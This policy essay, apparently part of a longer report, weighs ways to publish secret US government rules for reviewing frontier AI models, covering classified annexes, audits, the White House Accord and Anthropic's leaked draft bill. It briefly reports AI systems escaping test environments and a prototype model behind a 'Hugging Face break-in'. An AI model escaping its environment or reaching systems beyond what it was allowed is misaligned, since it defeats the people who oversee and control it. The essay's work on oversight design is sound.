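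Republican leaders already had most of these powers in 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies copied John Thune, the Senate majority leader, on their letter asking Trump to publish the framework. Democrats may be more eager to use these powers against a Republican president, but they may also settle for a closed briefing, which the administration could easily offer. A briefing would help committee members write a law that fits the framework, but it would not help Becker or Hendrix. If officials classified the whole briefing, members would be in much the same position as Wyden was in 2011.

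## Ways to publish the rules while protecting technical secrets

In a closed briefing, only a few lawmakers learn what a policy says. Governments have also tried arrangements that let the public read part of a policy, or at least learn how officials apply it. Most of these arrangements come from surveillance and cyber operations, and several are old enough to have a track record.

### Classified annexes

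In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. He published the main text but put sensitive matters, such as how to counter adversaries' use of AI, in a classified annex. The memorandum applies mainly to the government rather than to companies, according to *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

The public text set out each agency's role in testing frontier models. CAISI's predecessor would be the companies' main contact for voluntary testing, the Energy Department would examine nuclear risks, and the NSA would develop classified tests of how much a model could help with cyberattacks. Biden announced the NSA's secret tests without describing them, and nobody has pointed to any harm from the announcement.

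On his first day in office, Trump revoked the 2023 order that had called for the memorandum, and three days later he told officials to review everything done under that order. Neither of his orders named the memorandum, so readers couldn't tell from them whether it still applied. The status of the annex was even harder to track. People can check whether agencies are obeying a public rule by comparing its text with what the agencies do, but officials can drop or rewrite a secret annex without outsiders noticing.

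Officials may also put awkward material in a secret annex. In May 2013 the Obama administration published a short summary of its rules for drone strikes away from battlefields. The rules themselves stayed secret until August 2016, when the government released a redacted copy in response to a lawsuit. An annex is much safer if the public part contains the actual rules and people can understand them without the secret part.

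### Published criteria for secret decisions

When an American agency finds a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the supplier or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. In 2017 criminals used a stolen NSA tool in an attack that disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The NSA had reportedly exploited the underlying flaw for about five years before telling Microsoft. That November the White House published a charter explaining how officials decide whether to disclose a flaw.

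Under the charter, a board from ten departments and agencies decides whether to disclose each flaw. Its published criteria include how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider that decision every year. The individual decisions are secret, but anyone can argue that the criteria are wrong.

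It is much harder to tell whether officials follow the rules. The first official figures, for 2023, became public only in 2025, after Congress passed a law requiring reports. They showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which it had first considered in earlier years, so the yearly review seems to have some effect. But the government did not say how many flaws it kept secret, so 39 could be almost all the flaws it reviewed or a small fraction.

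The charter also exempts some flaws that the government obtains under agreements with other parties. This could be a large gap. In 2016, before the charter, the FBI bought a way into a dead terrorist's iPhone without buying the technical details, and then said it had nothing to submit for review.

### Cleared advocates

The US surveillance court usually hears only from the government. Since 2015 its judges have had to keep a list of at least five outsiders eligible for security clearances. They must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds that inappropriate.

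Judges rarely make these appointments. The federal courts reported that in 2018 the court received 1,318 applications and made nine appointments, all from the same three lawyers. Most applications are routine, so a low rate is not in itself a failure. The three lawyers persuaded the judge that the FBI was not keeping the records the law required when it searched intercepted messages for information about Americans, and the government lost its appeal on that point in 2019.

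An advocate is less useful when the problem is a false statement of fact. The court appointed no advocate for the FBI's four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, and the Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. An advocate would have read the same misleading files as the judge. In 2024 Congress also confined advocates to issues that the judge identifies, which makes it harder for them to raise a problem the judge has missed.

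Giving judges advisers with security clearances partly answers Sagar's objection that judges know too little to challenge the executive. A cryptographer with a clearance could have read Amazon's report on Fable in June and told a judge whether the jailbreak was serious. But someone has to choose the cryptographer, and the public still has to trust a person whose work it cannot see.

### Expiry dates

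An American official who classifies a document must normally set a date or event for its release, usually within ten years. The government automatically declassifies most records after 25 years. These periods are far too long for findings about AI models, because open-weight models catch up with closed ones in months.

Shorter renewal periods help only if renewal takes some effort. Suppose officials review each secret every six months and renew it 90% of the time. After two years, 66% (0.9^4) would still be secret, and after five years, 35%. If officials renew 99% of the time, 90% would still be secret after five years. The length of the period would probably matter less than requiring a named senior official to sign each renewal and explain it to Congress.

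An event may work better than a date as the trigger for declassifying AI secrets. For example, once testers show that an open-weight model can take over a small network, the government could release its secret finding that a closed model can do the same. This approach wouldn't suit instructions for making a pathogen, which remain dangerous however many people have them.

### Auditors who publish conclusions

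Outside reviewers can sometimes read all the secret material and publish their conclusions. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, reported on the secret programme that collected Americans' phone records. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The public could use that conclusion without seeing any case files.

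But the board depended on the government it was reviewing. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving too few members to act.

Private auditors have a different weakness, because the company they check usually pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy at industrial plants in Gujarat, India. For some plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met pollution limits, and the plants polluted less. Measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI model, but the motive to please a client is much the same. METR took no payment from OpenAI but still admitted worrying about whether companies would invite investigators again.

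### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Unlike the review framework, the two-page text is public, because Trump posted it on social media. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should have internal controls on their models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three layers. Because the accord covers training, it applies to models that companies never release, such as the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in.

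The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes reporting their findings to the public. Directors can use an auditor's report to fix problems, but a voter or a hospital would still be relying on the company's word.

In December the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

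| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim for a board committee to meet and review compliance |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the dates is also odd. A company could hire an auditor a month before it has standards to audit against, and its board committee might review compliance on the day the standards take effect. Hiring auditors early may still be useful if they help write the standards, although they would then be assessing their own work.

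The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." That is a sensible aim after the summer's break-ins. The accord would be much stronger if each auditor also published a page stating what it tested, what the company refused to show it, and whether it thought the controls worked.

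### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic proposed a law that would require the government to justify to a judge any decision to block an AI model. On 16 October 2026, Politico published the confidential draft, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

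Keeping the criteria public, even if some of the evidence were classified, would be a clear improvement on the June order. Lutnick would apparently have had to prove that the Fable jailbreak threatened harm on that scale, and Anthropic could have responded. Lutnick would probably have lost on the public evidence.

Safety advocates thought the draft made dangerous models too hard to stop. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how a ban would hurt the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. His objection seems a little unfair, since Commerce would have to prove a very large harm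 before the court could act. The requirement that the harm be "imminent" is a bigger problem. A developer might be about to publish the weights of a model that criminals would take a year to learn to use, and by the time the harm was imminent, nobody could recall the copies.

Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Companies could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The Gujarat experiment supports his prediction, because an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed.

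Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would set standards for evaluators. In June, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, discussed an earlier draft that built on the outside audits in an Illinois bill. Hashim concedes that Anthropic's draft improves on FRONTIER in some respects, including companies' security and model containment.

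Anthropic's draft AI safety bill became public through a leak. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), said the draft reflected proposals the company had advocated since June. The ideas were therefore already public, but critics couldn't object to wording they hadn't seen. Within four days of the leak, Anthropic said its language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Companies often show lawmakers draft bills in private and have no duty to publish them. But this draft contained no technical secrets, and a few days of public criticism exposed a problem that private circulation had not fixed.

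### Fusion centres and independent oversight

In July, Hersman proposed an AI threat fusion centre to combine companies' knowledge of their models with the government's intelligence about who might misuse them. She worried especially about biology, where government and industry have fewer established ways to share information than for cyberattacks. She cited similar proposals from three think tanks, including one to share national security intelligence with frontier developers.

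Such a centre could have helped in June, when Anthropic and the administration disagreed about the same jailbreak. But the record of fusion centres is mixed. The United States set up dozens after the attacks of September 2001 to share information about terrorism. A Senate investigation in 2012 examined 610 reports that the centres had drafted over about a year, and found that officials had cancelled 188 of them, often because they were useless or might violate people's rights. An AI centre would deal with far fewer companies and might do better. But it would tell the public nothing unless required to, and it could give the largest companies another way to learn rules that smaller ones can't read.

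Other proposals focus on checking the government. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, called for independent oversight after AI systems escaped their test environments. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need power to restrict a model temporarily, but it wants disclosure, access to courts and perhaps a congressional override. It wants these safeguards to apply whichever law the president uses, and to cover open-weight models too. Applying them under any law would have mattered in June, when Lutnick chose a legal route that avoided most of the usual checks.

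### Applying these designs to the review framework

The government told Protect Democracy that it could not separate out any releasable information from the 60 pages it found, according to Bot Mutiny. Yet its own index gives the framework's title, *Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models*, as well as its date and length. A more useful division is possible:

| Part | Public now | Public later | Restricted to cleared people |
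|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A description in words | The full threshold, once the NSA no longer uses anything similar | Test tasks and pass mark |
| Procedures | The text | Each revision | Technical security details |
| Legal basis | The authority relied on | | |
| Partners | Selection criteria and number | Names, at general release or after six months | Names that still need protection |
| Results | Yearly totals | A summary for each model | Methods of attack and unrepaired flaws |

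The NSA could publish a written description of the hacking ability that triggers a review, much as OpenAI does for its "critical" level. The objections about gaming and foreign intelligence apply mainly to the test tasks and pass mark, which would stay secret. Trump's order has already revealed that the concern is hacking, so a general description would give away little more. A developer who submits a model should learn whether the model crossed the threshold and be able to challenge the finding before a security-cleared expert from outside the NSA.

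The agency could also do what Anthropic did for unrepaired flaws and publish a hash of the document on the day it sets the threshold, after adding random text so that nobody can find the contents by testing guesses. When the NSA declassifies the threshold, anyone could check that it had not quietly changed the threshold to catch a company the president disliked. Until then, adversaries would learn from a new hash only that the document had changed. A hash can't show that the NSA applied the threshold fairly, so cleared reviewers would still need to examine some of its decisions.

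Officials could publish the framework's procedures immediately, leaving out details of the systems that protect unreleased models, and give the full text to the congressional intelligence committees. If officials think other passages could help an adversary, they should explain why to the committees before removing those passages.

The legal basis should also be public now. Officials can name the statute or constitutional power they rely on without publishing their lawyers' advice. If they rely only on companies' consent, they can say that.

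Partners' names need more care because a list could help a thief. That risk mostly ends at general release, so officials could publish the names then. Under this rule, officials would have named about 20 organisations for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A six-month limit on secrecy would cover models that never reach general release, and officials could renew it for a particular partner if they gave a reason. Some companies would object to revealing their customers, but they could warn customers before granting access. Competitors could then check whether officials had followed the published criteria, and committees could check sooner if they saw the names as officials approved them.

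Publishing test results raises stronger objections than publishing anything except the test tasks. One worry is that results could steer criminals to the best model for their purposes. There are also so few developers that even a yearly total of one rejected model might identify the company, though a total reveals less than announcing each rejection would. The government could publish a summary of each model's results around its release, as AISI did about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra came out. If a developer withholds the model, the government could publish the summary after six months, roughly when open-weight models catch up, unless a senior official renews the secrecy.

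Trump could publish the procedures, legal basis and selection criteria without asking Congress. A dependable right to challenge the NSA's findings would need a statute, because a later president could revoke a right created by executive order.
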